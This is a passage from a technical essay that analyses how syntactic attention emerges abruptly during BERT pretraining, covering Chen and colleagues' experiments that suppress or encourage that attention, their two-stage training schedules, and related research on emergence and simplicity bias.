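where $p$ belongs to the acceptable sentence and $\bar p$ to the unacceptable one. Both curves still rise abruptly.

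The BLiMP version needs care because it is a logistic function of $\log p - \log \bar p$, which behaves almost like a threshold when the difference is large. For the example pair that scores -0.8 and -6.0, it would be 0.99, and a wider gap would hardly change it. The published averages, however, lie only between about 0.5 and a little over 0.6. If every pair had the same difference, an average of 0.6 would correspond to a difference of just 0.4, where the function is nearly straight. The paper also describes $p$ in terms of the special token at the start of the sentence, while accuracy uses the pseudo-log-likelihood, so the continuous curve may differ from the accuracy curve in more than the missing threshold.

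The loss is better evidence of a sudden change than BLiMP accuracy. It is an average of log-probabilities with no threshold, the kind of measure Schaeffer and colleagues recommended, and it falls steeply in the same window. Their argument was also about comparisons between separate models of different sizes, whereas here a single network changes quickly during training. Scoring may exaggerate how sharply BLiMP accuracy rises, but it cannot have produced the drop in the loss.

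Later work has narrowed the sceptical claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined performance on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. It compared accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also argues that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, remains discontinuous after a change of metric.

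By November 2026 the dispute had moved on to the harder question of which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, considers this question open. It concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in internal representations. BERT is an unusually good case for studying the question because UAS, which measures something inside the network, also jumps.

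### Could the time axis create it?

A curve can also look steep because its horizontal axis counts training steps, which vary in how far they move the weights. If the optimizer made much larger updates between steps 20,000 and 30,000, progress that was steady relative to the distance moved would look sudden.

The learning rate does not explain the drop, since it peaked at step 10,000 and was already declining. To rule out less visible causes, Chen and colleagues replotted the loss, UAS and BLiMP accuracy against three other measures of progress:

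- the overall size of the weights;
- the distance between the current weights and the random starting weights;
- the total distance that the weights have travelled, including detours.

The abrupt changes remain on all three axes. The travelled distance is only approximate because the calculation joins the saved checkpoints with straight lines and misses any deviation between them. This matters less because the other two measures use only the weights at a checkpoint.

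The drop would also appear on a logarithmic axis, which researchers often use for scaling laws. From 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the amount of text grows by half. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.1, for example, the loss would fall by about 4%, too little to notice on a plot.

### How firmly can the onsets be dated?

The order of the two onsets is more certain than their exact timing. Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints less often later in training, and in one calculation they measured the size of the UAS jump over 5,000 steps, half the length of the whole drop. Changes that occur within a few thousand steps of each other can therefore look simultaneous. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for the short-segment test, where the improvements at different context lengths may have come one after another, but too quickly to show up at separate checkpoints.

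MultiBERTs offers a partial check with models from other researchers. Five of its 25 runs include intermediate checkpoints. In those runs, UAS has risen and levelled off by step 20,000, BLiMP accuracy appears to have risen too, and the loss falls much more slowly afterwards. Chen and colleagues consider this compatible with the same transition.

Compatible is the right word, because the checkpoints are too far apart to show how sudden the change was. A UAS curve that jumped within 1,000 steps and one that rose evenly from the start would look the same if the first useful measurement came at step 20,000. The checkpoints cannot show whether UAS rose before BLiMP accuracy either. They do confirm that syntactic attention appears early and then stays at about the same level. In the 25 finished models, UAS lies between roughly 0.38 and 0.46. (Within that range, models with higher UAS do not score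 higher on BLiMP, which matters for the question of cause.)

The MultiBERTs models had also finished the transition by about the step where Chen and colleagues' models began it, despite a very similar training recipe. The fully trained MultiBERTs score about 0.83 to 0.84 on BLiMP, compared with 0.75 for Chen and colleagues' models at step 300,000. Something in the training setup evidently affects when the transition happens and perhaps how well the model performs afterward.

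The sudden drop might depend on hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate and weight decay that researchers fix before training. Chen and colleagues mention work that traces abrupt transitions to poorly chosen hyperparameters, and they accept that the transition might disappear with the right architecture and optimizer settings. Their three baseline runs cannot rule this out because they differ only in the random seed. If the loss fell gradually at a different learning rate, the attention heads might still form and the model might still learn grammar afterward, but the suddenness would be a result of the training setup and would need no explanation in terms of language.

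### What averages conceal

The loss and the BLiMP score both average over very different things, so they can easily hide a decline in any one of them. Most of the grammatical areas in BLiMP improve clearly at the capabilities onset, but Chen and colleagues found that some get worse at the structure onset. They call this intriguing but do not explain it. If 10 of BLiMP's 67 tests lost 10 points each and the other 57 gained 5 each, the overall score would still rise by nearly 3 points.

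A model can lose points in this way if its earlier correct answers didn't come from knowing the grammatical rule. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) examined grammatical tests separately and identified phases of training in which models follow word frequency or the immediate context instead of a general grammatical rule. If the acceptable sentences in a test contain the more common words, a model that prefers common words will do well on it. Its score will fall when it starts to use other cues, even though it is closer to learning the rule. This may be what happens in BERT at the structure onset, though nobody has shown it for these tests.

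Uneven curves appear in left-to-right models as well as in BERT. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) tracked individual BLiMP tests in such models and found that many curves rose quickly and flattened out, while others were S-shaped, U-shaped or erratic. A single capabilities onset therefore summarizes many different curves, some of which have no clear onset.

The loss can hide sudden changes in the same way. Suppose a model learns 100 skills, each of which lowers the loss by 0.04 within a few hundred steps. If it learns them all between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the loss drops sharply, by 4 in that window. If it learns them at evenly spaced times over 300,000 steps, the loss falls by only 0.13 in each window of 10,000 steps, so the curve looks smooth even though the model learned every skill abruptly.

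Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this is the normal state of affairs. (Saphra is also an author of the BERT study.) They look at the loss on each example separately, and they also split each change in that loss into parts that belong to different directions of movement in the space of weights. For an example $x$ and weights $\theta_t$ at checkpoint $t$, the simplest version of the split is

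$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

For each direction $b$, the first factor is how steeply the loss on $x$ changes along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the weights along it. The full method, POLCA, also corrects for curvature. It sums the contributions over time to get a curve for each example and direction, then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

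The first test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits require the model to carry a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit but not the skill of carrying. Even in the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the digits involved one. With POLCA, the best group reached 97%. In 35.5% of the POLCA groups, the break in the curve came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened. None of the groups from the ordinary loss curves had such a late break.

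They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They discarded directions along which the loss had not improved overall, which left 26. Of these, 22 had at least one group of words with a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, consisted of places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss curve along one direction dropped suddenly, while the ordinary loss on the same words declined smoothly.

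The groups are convincing evidence that the model learns recognisable skills at particular times, but the count of hidden breakthroughs is less convincing. Kangaslahti and colleagues locate each break with the same formula as the BERT study, which returns a training step for any curve. Their definition of a hidden breakthrough requires that step to be late enough but sets no minimum size for the bend, so a gentle late bend would count. The 51% and 97% are the best results among many groups, so they don't show what the method typically finds.

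Models can also make progress while the loss curve is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained mostly shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks where performance stays flat for a long time and then improves suddenly. During the flat stretch, the models often developed an interpretable partial solution, so the sudden improvement completed a process that had already begun. The models also tended to produce repetitive output during this stretch, and their internal vectors for different tokens became nearly parallel.

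Chen and colleagues compare syntactic attention to language models' ability to suggest legal chess moves, since both seem to be prerequisites for a later ability. In chess, the later ability is finding a move that gives checkmate, which only large models can do. It seems to appear abruptly, although the models' ability to suggest legal moves had been improving steadily. The comparison works only in part, because syntactic attention itself appears abruptly. If BERT makes gradual progress towards it before step 20,000, UAS does not detect that progress.

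## What happens if syntactic attention is suppressed or encouraged throughout training?

Chen and colleagues tested whether BERT's grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention by training it from scratch with an extra loss term that penalised or rewarded attention between syntactically linked words. With the penalty, BERT scored lower on BLiMP than it did without the extra term. With the reward, its BLiMP score was unchanged, but it became much worse at filling in hidden words.

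### The syntactic regularizer

A regularizer is a term that researchers add to the loss to steer training towards some solutions and away from others. This one needs a dependency tree for every sentence in the passage. For each link between a word $x_i$ and its dependent $x_j$, let $m_{i \to j}$ be the largest attention weight from $x_i$ to $x_j$ in any head of any layer, and $m_{j \to i}$ the largest in the other direction. The link's score is their sum:

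$$\gamma(x_i, x_j) = m_{i \to j} + m_{j \to i}$$

The two maxima may come from different heads. Take "Birds build ugly nests" again, with the invented heads A and B. Suppose that they are the only heads, and that B has the larger weight only from "nests" to "build". The scores are then:

| Link | From dependent to parent | From parent to dependent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, build | 0.30 (head A) | 0.20 (head A) | 0.50 |
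| ugly, nests | 0.70 (head A) | 0.10 (head A) | 0.80 |
| nests, build | 0.80 (head B) | 0.15 (head A) | 0.95 |

Each score lies between 0 and 2, and here they add up to 2.25. The full loss for a passage is

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

where $D(x_i)$ is the set of dependents of $x_i$, so that the double sum counts every link once. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the intervention. If it is positive, syntactic attention adds to the loss and training reduces it, which gives the suppressed model (BERT SAS- in the paper). If it is negative, syntactic attention lowers the loss, which gives the encouraged model (BERT SAS+).

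The trees come from the parser in spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, so they contain some errors. Chen and colleagues describe using these parses only for the Wikipedia part of the training text, which suggests that they did not apply the regularizer to the books. UAS is measured on newspaper text with labels from a different parser, so when the regularizer changes UAS, its effect must have carried over to other text.

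The encouraged model also gets something that BERT normally lacks, which is a parser's opinion of which words belong together.

### Why suppression reaches every head

Training adjusts the weights according to the gradient, and the gradient of a maximum depends only on the largest item. Suppose three heads put 0.70, 0.55 and 0.20 of their attention from "ugly" on "nests". The penalty on that direction at first acts only on the head with 0.70. Once training has pushed that head below 0.55, the penalty acts on the second head instead.

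To bring the score near zero, training has to reduce the weight on the link in every head where it is sizeable. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer tend to behave alike, so other heads may well put nearly as much weight on the link as the leading head does. If the penalty applied only to a fixed set of heads, the remaining heads could put weight on the link instead without being penalized.

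The reward is much easier to satisfy, because one strong head in each direction is enough. For "Birds build ugly nests", two heads could be enough for the full reward, one linking "Birds" with "build" and "ugly" with "nests" in both directions, and the other linking "nests" with "build". In general, a sentence needs as many heads as its best-connected word has syntactic neighbours, which is rarely more than about ten. Most of the 144 heads are therefore free, in principle, for other work.

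The attention weights from each word add up to one, so suppressing some of them raises others. Suppose head A's score for "ugly" and "nests" drops until the weight falls from 0.70 to 0.40. The softmax function then doubles the other weights from "ugly", to 0.10 for "Birds", 0.20 for "build", 0.10 for "ugly" itself and 0.20 for the separator. Attending to the separator probably lets a head do nothing, so a head can avoid the penalty without finding anything useful to attend to.

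The penalty also acts more strongly on some weights than on others. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that softmax converts into the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, then

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{ij}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}(1 - \alpha_{ij})$$

This is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5, but only about 0.002 when a head spreads attention evenly over 512 tokens. The penalty therefore has little effect on a head with no preference for any word, and affects the head more as it starts to concentrate on a syntactic neighbour.

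### How strong is the penalty?

A passage of 512 tokens might contain 400 dependency links. If each link scores 1, the sum is 400, and with $\lambda = 0.001$ the penalty is 0.4. That is substantial compared with the normal model's MLM loss of 1.77 after 100,000 steps. If attention were spread evenly, each link would score about 0.004 and the penalty would be 0.0016, so it adds almost nothing to the loss at the start of training.

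The published formula adds the scores without dividing by the number of links, but this matters less because every passage has the same length in tokens. A larger gap is that Chen and colleagues give no value of $\lambda$ for the encouraged model, though they state 0.001 for the runs in which they later switched the penalty off. The two interventions may therefore differ in strength as well as direction, so comparing the sizes of their effects would be unwise.

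At $\lambda = 0.001$, the penalty discourages syntactic attention but does not forbid it. Raising the score of one link from 0 to 1 adds 0.001 to the training loss. The MLM loss is an average over about 77 hidden words, so the link lowers the training loss overall if it reduces the summed loss on those words by more than 0.077. Making a single hidden word about 8% more probable would be enough.

When 15% of the words are masked, only about 28% of the dependency links involve a masked word. A network could keep syntactic attention near the mask tokens, where it is most likely to help, and lose it elsewhere. UAS averages over all words and would barely reflect the remaining syntactic attention, so a low UAS does not prove that the suppressed model has stopped using syntactic attention altogether.

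### The scores

Penalizing syntactic attention with the regularizer prevented the sharp rise in UAS, and rewarding it made the rise come sooner. The table shows the models' average performance over three seeds, with standard errors. The loss is the MLM loss without the regularization term.

| Model | Steps | MLM loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100,000 | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
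| Encouraged | 100,000 | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Suppressed | 100,000 | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Normal | 300,000 | 1.55 ± 0.00 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
| Encouraged | 300,000 | 2.17 ± 0.04 | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |
| Suppressed | 300,000 | 1.76 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |

Both interventions made the model worse at its training task. At step 300,000, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct word was 0.21 in the normal model, 0.17 in the suppressed model and 0.11 in the encouraged model.

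Some of this damage is expected because training minimises the sum of the MLM loss and the regularizer. Unless the same weights are best for both, the MLM loss will end up higher than if training had minimised it alone. A penalty on attention to every fifth word would probably raise the loss too. BLiMP and GLUE are more informative because neither score includes the regularizer.

### Grammar and prediction come apart

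The suppressed model's BLiMP score was 0.07 below normal at step 100,000 and 0.13 below at step 300,000. It stayed above the 0.50 expected from guessing, but at step 300,000 the model, a 12-layer transformer, did only about as well on average as Warstadt and colleagues' 5-gram model, which scored 61.2%.

Suppression seems to harm the model's sentence judgements beyond its effect on overall performance. In the table, the suppressed model at step 300,000 and the normal model at step 100,000 were about equally good at filling in hidden words, with losses of 1.76 and 1.77. Their GLUE scores were also close, at 0.73 and 0.74. But on BLiMP, which tests sentence judgements, the suppressed model scored 0.62 and the normal model 0.74.

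The encouraged model had the opposite profile. Its loss was the highest in the table at each checkpoint, yet its BLiMP score matched the normal model's. If we sort all six rows by MLM loss, GLUE follows the loss closely:

| MLM loss | GLUE | BLiMP | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 | Normal |
| 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 | Suppressed |
| 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | Normal |
| 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | Suppressed |
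| 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 | Encouraged |
| 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | Encouraged |

BLiMP scores do not follow the loss at all, and both low scores come from the suppressed model. This is the experiment's best evidence that the penalty damages something specific to grammar, and it also explains why GLUE scores could nearly recover. The suppressed model's predictions kept improving, and most GLUE tasks apparently depend more on good predictions than on grammatical precision. Fine-tuning may also have helped by allowing the network to change its attention.

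The size of the BLiMP effect is uncertain. Chen and colleagues report that the gap at step 100,000 is significant under a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. From the rounded figures, the gap is about 1.9 times its standard error. With only three runs per model, the usual 5% threshold is a little over 2, so the result is borderline.

At step 300,000 the ratio is about 1.8, but this is not independent confirmation because it comes from the same runs at a later checkpoint. The encouraged and suppressed models differ more clearly at that step, by 0.15, which is 2.9 times the standard error of the difference. The apparent fall in the suppressed model's score, from 0.67 to 0.62, is well within the noise.

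Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. "Necessary" is fair if it means that a model under this penalty does not reach normal accuracy within 300,000 steps. It is too strong if it means that the model learns no grammar without syntactic attention, and their own discussion allows that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the abilities. (Whether the penalty removes only syntactic attention is a further question.)

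Intervening throughout training also detects attention heads that matter only during part of it. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* suggests that GPT-2's subject-verb heads may have mattered only earlier in training, but it could not test this because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public.

### Why more syntactic attention did not help

The model encouraged to use syntactic attention got an early lead in MLM loss and then fell far behind. Chen and colleagues see this as simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to settle on simple solutions early, even when more complex ones would work better later. They consider syntactic attention such a solution because people can interpret it. They compare the reward to a curriculum that presents easy examples first, which may speed up early learning without improving the final model.

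The experiment doesn't quite test this, because the reward never stopped. The encouraged model may have done badly at step 300,000 because it had learned syntactic attention too early, or because the reward was still distorting its attention. Rewarding syntactic attention for only the first few thousand steps and then training normally would separate these explanations. The paper's two-stage runs all begin with suppression instead.

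It is also unclear what the reward displaced. About ten precise heads could satisfy it, so a shortage of heads is not an obvious explanation. The difficulty may be precision, because a head that always finds the right parent needs good information about the sentence. Many imprecise heads may be easier to train than a few precise ones. If the head with the maximum varies from sentence to sentence, the reward will affect many heads.

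The model rewarded for syntactic attention scored 0.77 on BLiMP at the last checkpoint, against 0.75 for the normal model, whose score had a standard error of 0.05. This is a small gain for a model that had a parser's help throughout training. It would make sense if grammatical ability required a certain amount of syntactic attention but did not benefit from more.

The timing offers some support for such a threshold. BLiMP accuracy starts to rise sharply after UAS has levelled off in the normal model, but while UAS is still rising rapidly in the encouraged model. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention only has to reach some threshold, not stabilise. A threshold would also fit the 25 finished MultiBERTs models, in which small differences in UAS did not predict BLiMP scores, since all of them may have been above it. But nobody has located the threshold. Training models with a range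 of $\lambda$ values between the two extremes could show whether BLiMP accuracy rises with UAS and then levels off.

### The alternative strategy

Suppressing syntactic attention changed both the shape of the loss curve and its final level. The suppressed model's loss began to fall faster at about step 6,000, after roughly 0.8 billion tokens, while the learning rate was still warming up. It then declined gradually, without a steep drop like the one the normal model showed from about step 20,000.

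For a short time, the suppressed model therefore predicted hidden words better than both the normal and the encouraged model. The normal model then had its own drop in loss and overtook it. Chen and colleagues call the early break the alternative strategy onset, because a model with little syntactic attention must have found another way to improve its predictions. They describe this strategy as using "long range semantic content rather than local syntactic structure".

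The first evidence comes from the short-segment test. The normal model improved at every segment length at the structure onset. The suppressed model began to improve on the longest segments, which have about ten tokens of context, at the alternative strategy onset, and then improved on shorter segments one after another.

Word association would produce this order. Suppose, to simplify, that each visible word has a 10% chance of being a useful clue to the hidden one, regardless of its position. The chance of at least one clue is 65% with ten visible words and 19% with two. A model that ignores word order will therefore improve first where many words are visible. To do well with only two neighbours, it has to use their order to predict what kind of word fits between them.

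The successive improvements may also explain the gentle slope. If the model gets better with ten tokens of context, then with eight, then with six, the total loss can fall smoothly even though each improvement is abrupt. It is less certain that the normal model differs, because its checkpoints are too sparse to rule out a similar but rapid sequence. Chen and colleagues are more confident that performance on the short segments initially rises faster in the suppressed model.

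"Long range" is a loose term here, though, because many sentences are longer than ten tokens and plenty of dependency links span that distance. The test shows that the suppressed model benefits first from having more words nearby, but not that it uses the paragraph's topic or anything else from distant sentences.

### Where the attention goes

The other evidence is the models' attention at step 100,000. The normal model gives most of its attention to the nearest words. The suppressed model gives them much less, and how strongly one word attends to another depends little on the distance between them. This fits a strategy that selects words by meaning.

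It also fits a simpler explanation, which is that dependency links are often short. In the text that Clark and colleagues used, a rule that makes every word depend on the next one is right about 26% of the time. A penalty on syntactic links is therefore partly a penalty on attention to nearby words, and it would reduce that attention even if the network had found no new strategy. Measuring attention between neighbouring words with no syntactic link would be a better test, because the penalty does not apply to them directly. The published averages combine linked and unlinked neighbours.

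Chen and colleagues also measured how concentrated the attention was, using its entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy is zero if all of a word's attention is on one token, and it rises as the attention spreads out. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, and four equal weights have an entropy of 1.39. The maximum over 512 tokens is 6.24.

The paper contradicts itself about the suppressed model's entropy. According to the text, it is higher than the normal model's, but according to the figure caption, it is lower and attention is sparser. The text also concludes that the model stays focused on a small number of tokens, which would follow only from lower entropy, so "higher" is probably a mistake.

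Lower entropy is compatible with the weak effect of distance. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of a word's attention on a token two places away in one passage and on a token 40 places away in another. Its attention is concentrated on one token in each passage, but its average over many passages is spread thinly across all distances.

Even so, low entropy would not show that the model focuses on meaningful words. When the penalty pushes attention off syntactic neighbours, a head can easily shift it to the separator token, and a head that puts nearly all its attention there has very low entropy but contributes almost nothing. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that attention weights do not directly measure importance. It would help to list the words that receive the suppressed model's attention and to test the model on shuffled input, which should do little harm if the model relies on word association.

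The most plausible explanation is still that the suppressed model learned word associations first. This would explain why longer segments improved before shorter ones, and it fits a BLiMP score near that of a 5-gram model. The evidence that the model used a specifically semantic strategy is weaker.

### Do the two strategies compete?

Chen and colleagues also argue that syntactic attention competes with the alternative strategy and normally holds it back, because the loss falls sooner when they suppress syntactic attention.

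At step 6,000, the normal model has hardly any syntactic attention. Its UAS is still about 0.1, and the version of the measure without a threshold also rises abruptly much later. If the alternative strategy is available at step 6,000, it is hard to see how syntactic attention, which appears at step 20,000, could be holding it back.

Perhaps the normal model's attention heads already favour syntactic neighbours slightly, too weakly for UAS to detect but enough to keep the heads from doing anything else. The penalty would remove that preference. The penalty might also speed up learning for a reason unrelated to competition. It acts directly on the attention weights, and because AdamW rescales its steps, even a small gradient can move the network noticeably if the other gradients are small too.

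The encouraged model's loss also improved early. Competition can explain this if the reward simply makes syntactic attention develop sooner. But the loss improved early whether attention was pushed towards syntactic neighbours or away from them, as one would expect if the normal model's attention were slow to develop and almost any push would help. Penalising attention between randomly chosen pairs of words, the same distances apart as the syntactic neighbours, could separate the two explanations. If this also produced a break near step 6,000, the early break would have little to do with syntax.

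Work on left-to-right models offers indirect support for the idea that specialised heads have drawbacks. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied how well a model's word probabilities predict the time people take to read each word. In three of four reading-time datasets, the fit was best around when specialised heads emerged and got worse with further training.

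Aoyama and Wilcox got mixed results when they disabled heads one at a time in trained models, but regularization during pretraining suppressed the specialised heads and lessened the decline in the models' fit to human reading times. They conclude that the emergence of these heads changes what the model learns afterwards, and that the heads' attention patterns are not the main cause of the decline. This resembles the competition that Chen and colleagues propose, although matching human reading times is a different goal from predicting hidden words.

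If the strategies do compete in BERT, a model might benefit from learning the alternative first and syntactic attention afterwards. Permanent suppression cannot test this, so Chen and colleagues also trained models with the penalty removed partway through.

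## What happens if syntactic attention is suppressed only at first?

When Chen and colleagues penalised syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps, BERT developed it sooner and more strongly than usual, and its loss at step 100,000 was slightly lower than normal. By step 300,000 this advantage had disappeared. When the penalty lasted much longer, the usual jump in UAS never occurred.

### The two-stage runs

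Each run started with the penalty on syntactic attention at λ = 0.001. At a chosen step, Chen and colleagues set λ to zero, and training continued on the ordinary MLM loss. They tried a range of steps for this change, with three seeds for each. The briefly suppressed model trained with the penalty for 3,000 steps, or about 0.4 billion tokens.

They compared the models at step 100,000. This puts late releases at a disadvantage, because a model released at step 40,000 would have had only 60,000 steps of ordinary training, compared with 97,000 for one released at step 3,000. They therefore also compared the models 50,000 steps after release, which favours late releases because those models have trained for longer overall. The pattern was the same, except that the loss improved less in the models with short first stages, as one would expect.

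The outcome depended on when the release came relative to the alternative strategy onset, the early break at about 6,000 steps in the loss of the permanently suppressed model:

- **Release at 3,000 steps.** The structure onset came earlier than in the normal model, and UAS rose by more in the 5,000 steps after it.
- **Release during the alternative strategy transition.** These models were the worst on MLM loss, GLUE and BLiMP. They had the lowest scores in every grammatical area of BLiMP except ellipsis.
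- **Release well after the transition.** The damage to loss and test scores was smaller, but UAS no longer showed a clear jump.

The change in UAS was gradual across release steps. As the penalty lasted longer, the jump came later and became smaller until it disappeared.

### How large is the early gain?

The briefly suppressed model's scores are close to normal:

| Model | Steps | MLM loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
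|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100,000 | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Briefly suppressed | 100,000 | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| Normal | 300,000 | 1.55 ± 0.00 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
| Briefly suppressed | 300,000 | 1.55 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |

At step 100,000, the loss is 0.02 lower than the normal model's, so the typical probability of the correct word is about 2% higher in relative terms. Chen and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but the rounded figures cannot confirm that. Calculated from those figures, the difference is 1.4 standard errors, below the significance threshold of a little over 2, but the unrounded ratio could be well above the threshold.

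A more serious problem is that Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss at step 100,000. Picking the best of several noisy results makes it look better than it is. Suppose five release steps all had a true loss of 1.77, each measured with a standard error of 0.01. The best of the five would average about 1.76, and that difference of 0.01 is half the reported gain. Running the 3,000-step schedule again with new seeds would remove this bias.

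The earlier and larger jump in UAS is probably better evidence that brief suppression has an effect, because Chen and colleagues did not choose the release step by UAS. It also suggests that the gain could simply reflect a head start. The normal model's loss falls by 0.22 between steps 100,000 and 300,000. If loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of the step count, a gain of 0.02 at step 100,000 equals about 10,000 extra steps of training. The same lead at step 300,000 would lower the loss by only 0.007, which rounding could hide. A head start would therefore produce the result in the table without any lasting improvement in what the model learns.

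### What remains after 300,000 steps

Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions. To check for this, Chen and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the models' outputs. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the vocabulary, it is

$$\text{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w |p(w) - q(w)|$$

If one model gives "nests" a probability of 0.5 and "eggs" 0.3, the other gives them 0.4 each, and they agree on every other word, the distance is 0.1. By this measure, the briefly suppressed and normal models at first became more similar. The distance between them then levelled off slightly above the distance between two normal models with different seeds.

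Chen and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when inputs that have similar vectors in one network also have similar vectors in the other. The early-suppression models and the normal models diverged during the structure and capabilities onsets, then moved back towards the level of similarity found between two normal runs. Early suppression may therefore have a lasting effect on predictions even though the representations nearly converge. This evidence is weak because the three normal runs give only three pairs for comparison.

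A lasting difference in outputs doesn't necessarily mean that either model is better. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) switched a small language model to a different arrangement of hardware during training, which changes only how the computer rounds and orders its calculations. Switching after 10% of training had a large effect on the final model, while switching after 84% left it almost unchanged. Evidently, many kinds of early disturbance can lead a network to a different solution.

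### Could the effect reverse again?

Chen and colleagues chose the best release based on results at step 100,000, only a tenth of the way through the planned million steps. Results that early may not predict which model ends up better. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) applied weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights at every step, for only part of training. When they stopped the decay after 44% of training in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, its loss was 0.26 higher than that of a model trained without decay. Its loss fell below the other model's only after 73% of training, and finished 0.028 lower.

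Like Chen and colleagues, Arefin and colleagues compared schedules both at the same total step and after the same amount of training since release. In their 405-million-parameter model, the two comparisons ranked the early schedules differently. In Chen and colleagues' BERT study, both gave the same overall pattern, which makes the study's three outcomes more credible, but neither shows what would happen at a million steps.

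Their explanation for the delay also suggests how a 3,000-step penalty could have effects long after it ends. Weight decay left the weights smaller, so later updates of the same size changed them by a larger fraction. When Arefin and colleagues reset the size of the weights at the end of the decay, most of the final gain disappeared. The syntactic penalty might likewise leave BERT with weights that train faster, for reasons that have little to do with grammar. An easy first check would be to compare the size of the weights in the two BERT models at step 3,000.

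However, temporary regularization does not reliably help. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Models that used dropout for only the first 35% of training did worse than models that never used it.

### Is syntactic attention an example of simplicity bias?

*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* shows that transformers trained on natural language also have a simplicity bias, meaning that they tend to settle on simple solutions early. The models first learn interactions among a few tokens, and their error on these stops falling while they are still learning interactions among many tokens.

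Learning simple things first is often harmless, but a simple predictor can also prevent the model from learning a better one. If the correct word has probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's score, before softmax, has size $1 - p$. The gradient is 0.8 when $p = 0.2$, but only 0.05 once a simple cue has raised $p$ to 0.95, which leaves little signal for learning a second cue. BERT predicts most hidden words far from perfectly, so this problem should mainly affect the words that are easy to predict.

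Chen and colleagues argue that syntactic attention, which they consider simple because people can interpret it, is a predictor of this kind. They suggest that early suppression lets the model learn useful word associations that then give it better features for building syntactic attention. They also extend Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods trained on a lot of data beat methods built on human expertise. They think that even structure a network learns by itself can hold it back if it resembles a human theory of syntax.

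The two-stage results fit poorly with the idea that syntactic attention crowds out something better. If it did, the normal model should end up worse, but its loss had caught up by step 300,000. The briefly suppressed model also developed more syntactic attention than the normal model, and did so earlier, so it would be odd if its advantage came from avoiding syntactic attention.

The timing is also awkward because, under the penalty, the alternative strategy of word association appears some 14,000 steps before syntactic attention normally does. If networks learn simple things first, word association looks like the simpler of the two. Chen and colleagues themselves cite evidence that language models behave like n-gram models early in training and diverge from them later. A strategy that is easy for a linguist to describe may still be hard for a network to compute, since a head that finds a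 verb's subject needs a lot of information about the rest of the sentence.

The best model also did not reach the alternative strategy onset while the penalty was on, because the penalty was lifted 3,000 steps earlier. The model may have learned some word associations by then, but Chen and colleagues conclude that a model cannot go through the alternative strategy onset and then the structure onset. The benefit of brief suppression therefore cannot come from completing the alternative strategy first.

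Lifting the suppression late gives better evidence of crowding out, but in the opposite direction. A model that has already learned the alternative strategy, word association, does not develop the usual syntactic attention, even though it is free to and its predictions are worse than normal without it. If either strategy is a simple one that blocks a better one, it is probably word association.

Chen and colleagues could still be right about a harm their tests do not measure. They cite work in which too much simplicity bias makes models less robust to unusual data and their confidence estimates less accurate. The briefly suppressed model is worth testing for both problems, since its outputs still differ from normal.

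### Does BERT have a critical period for syntax?

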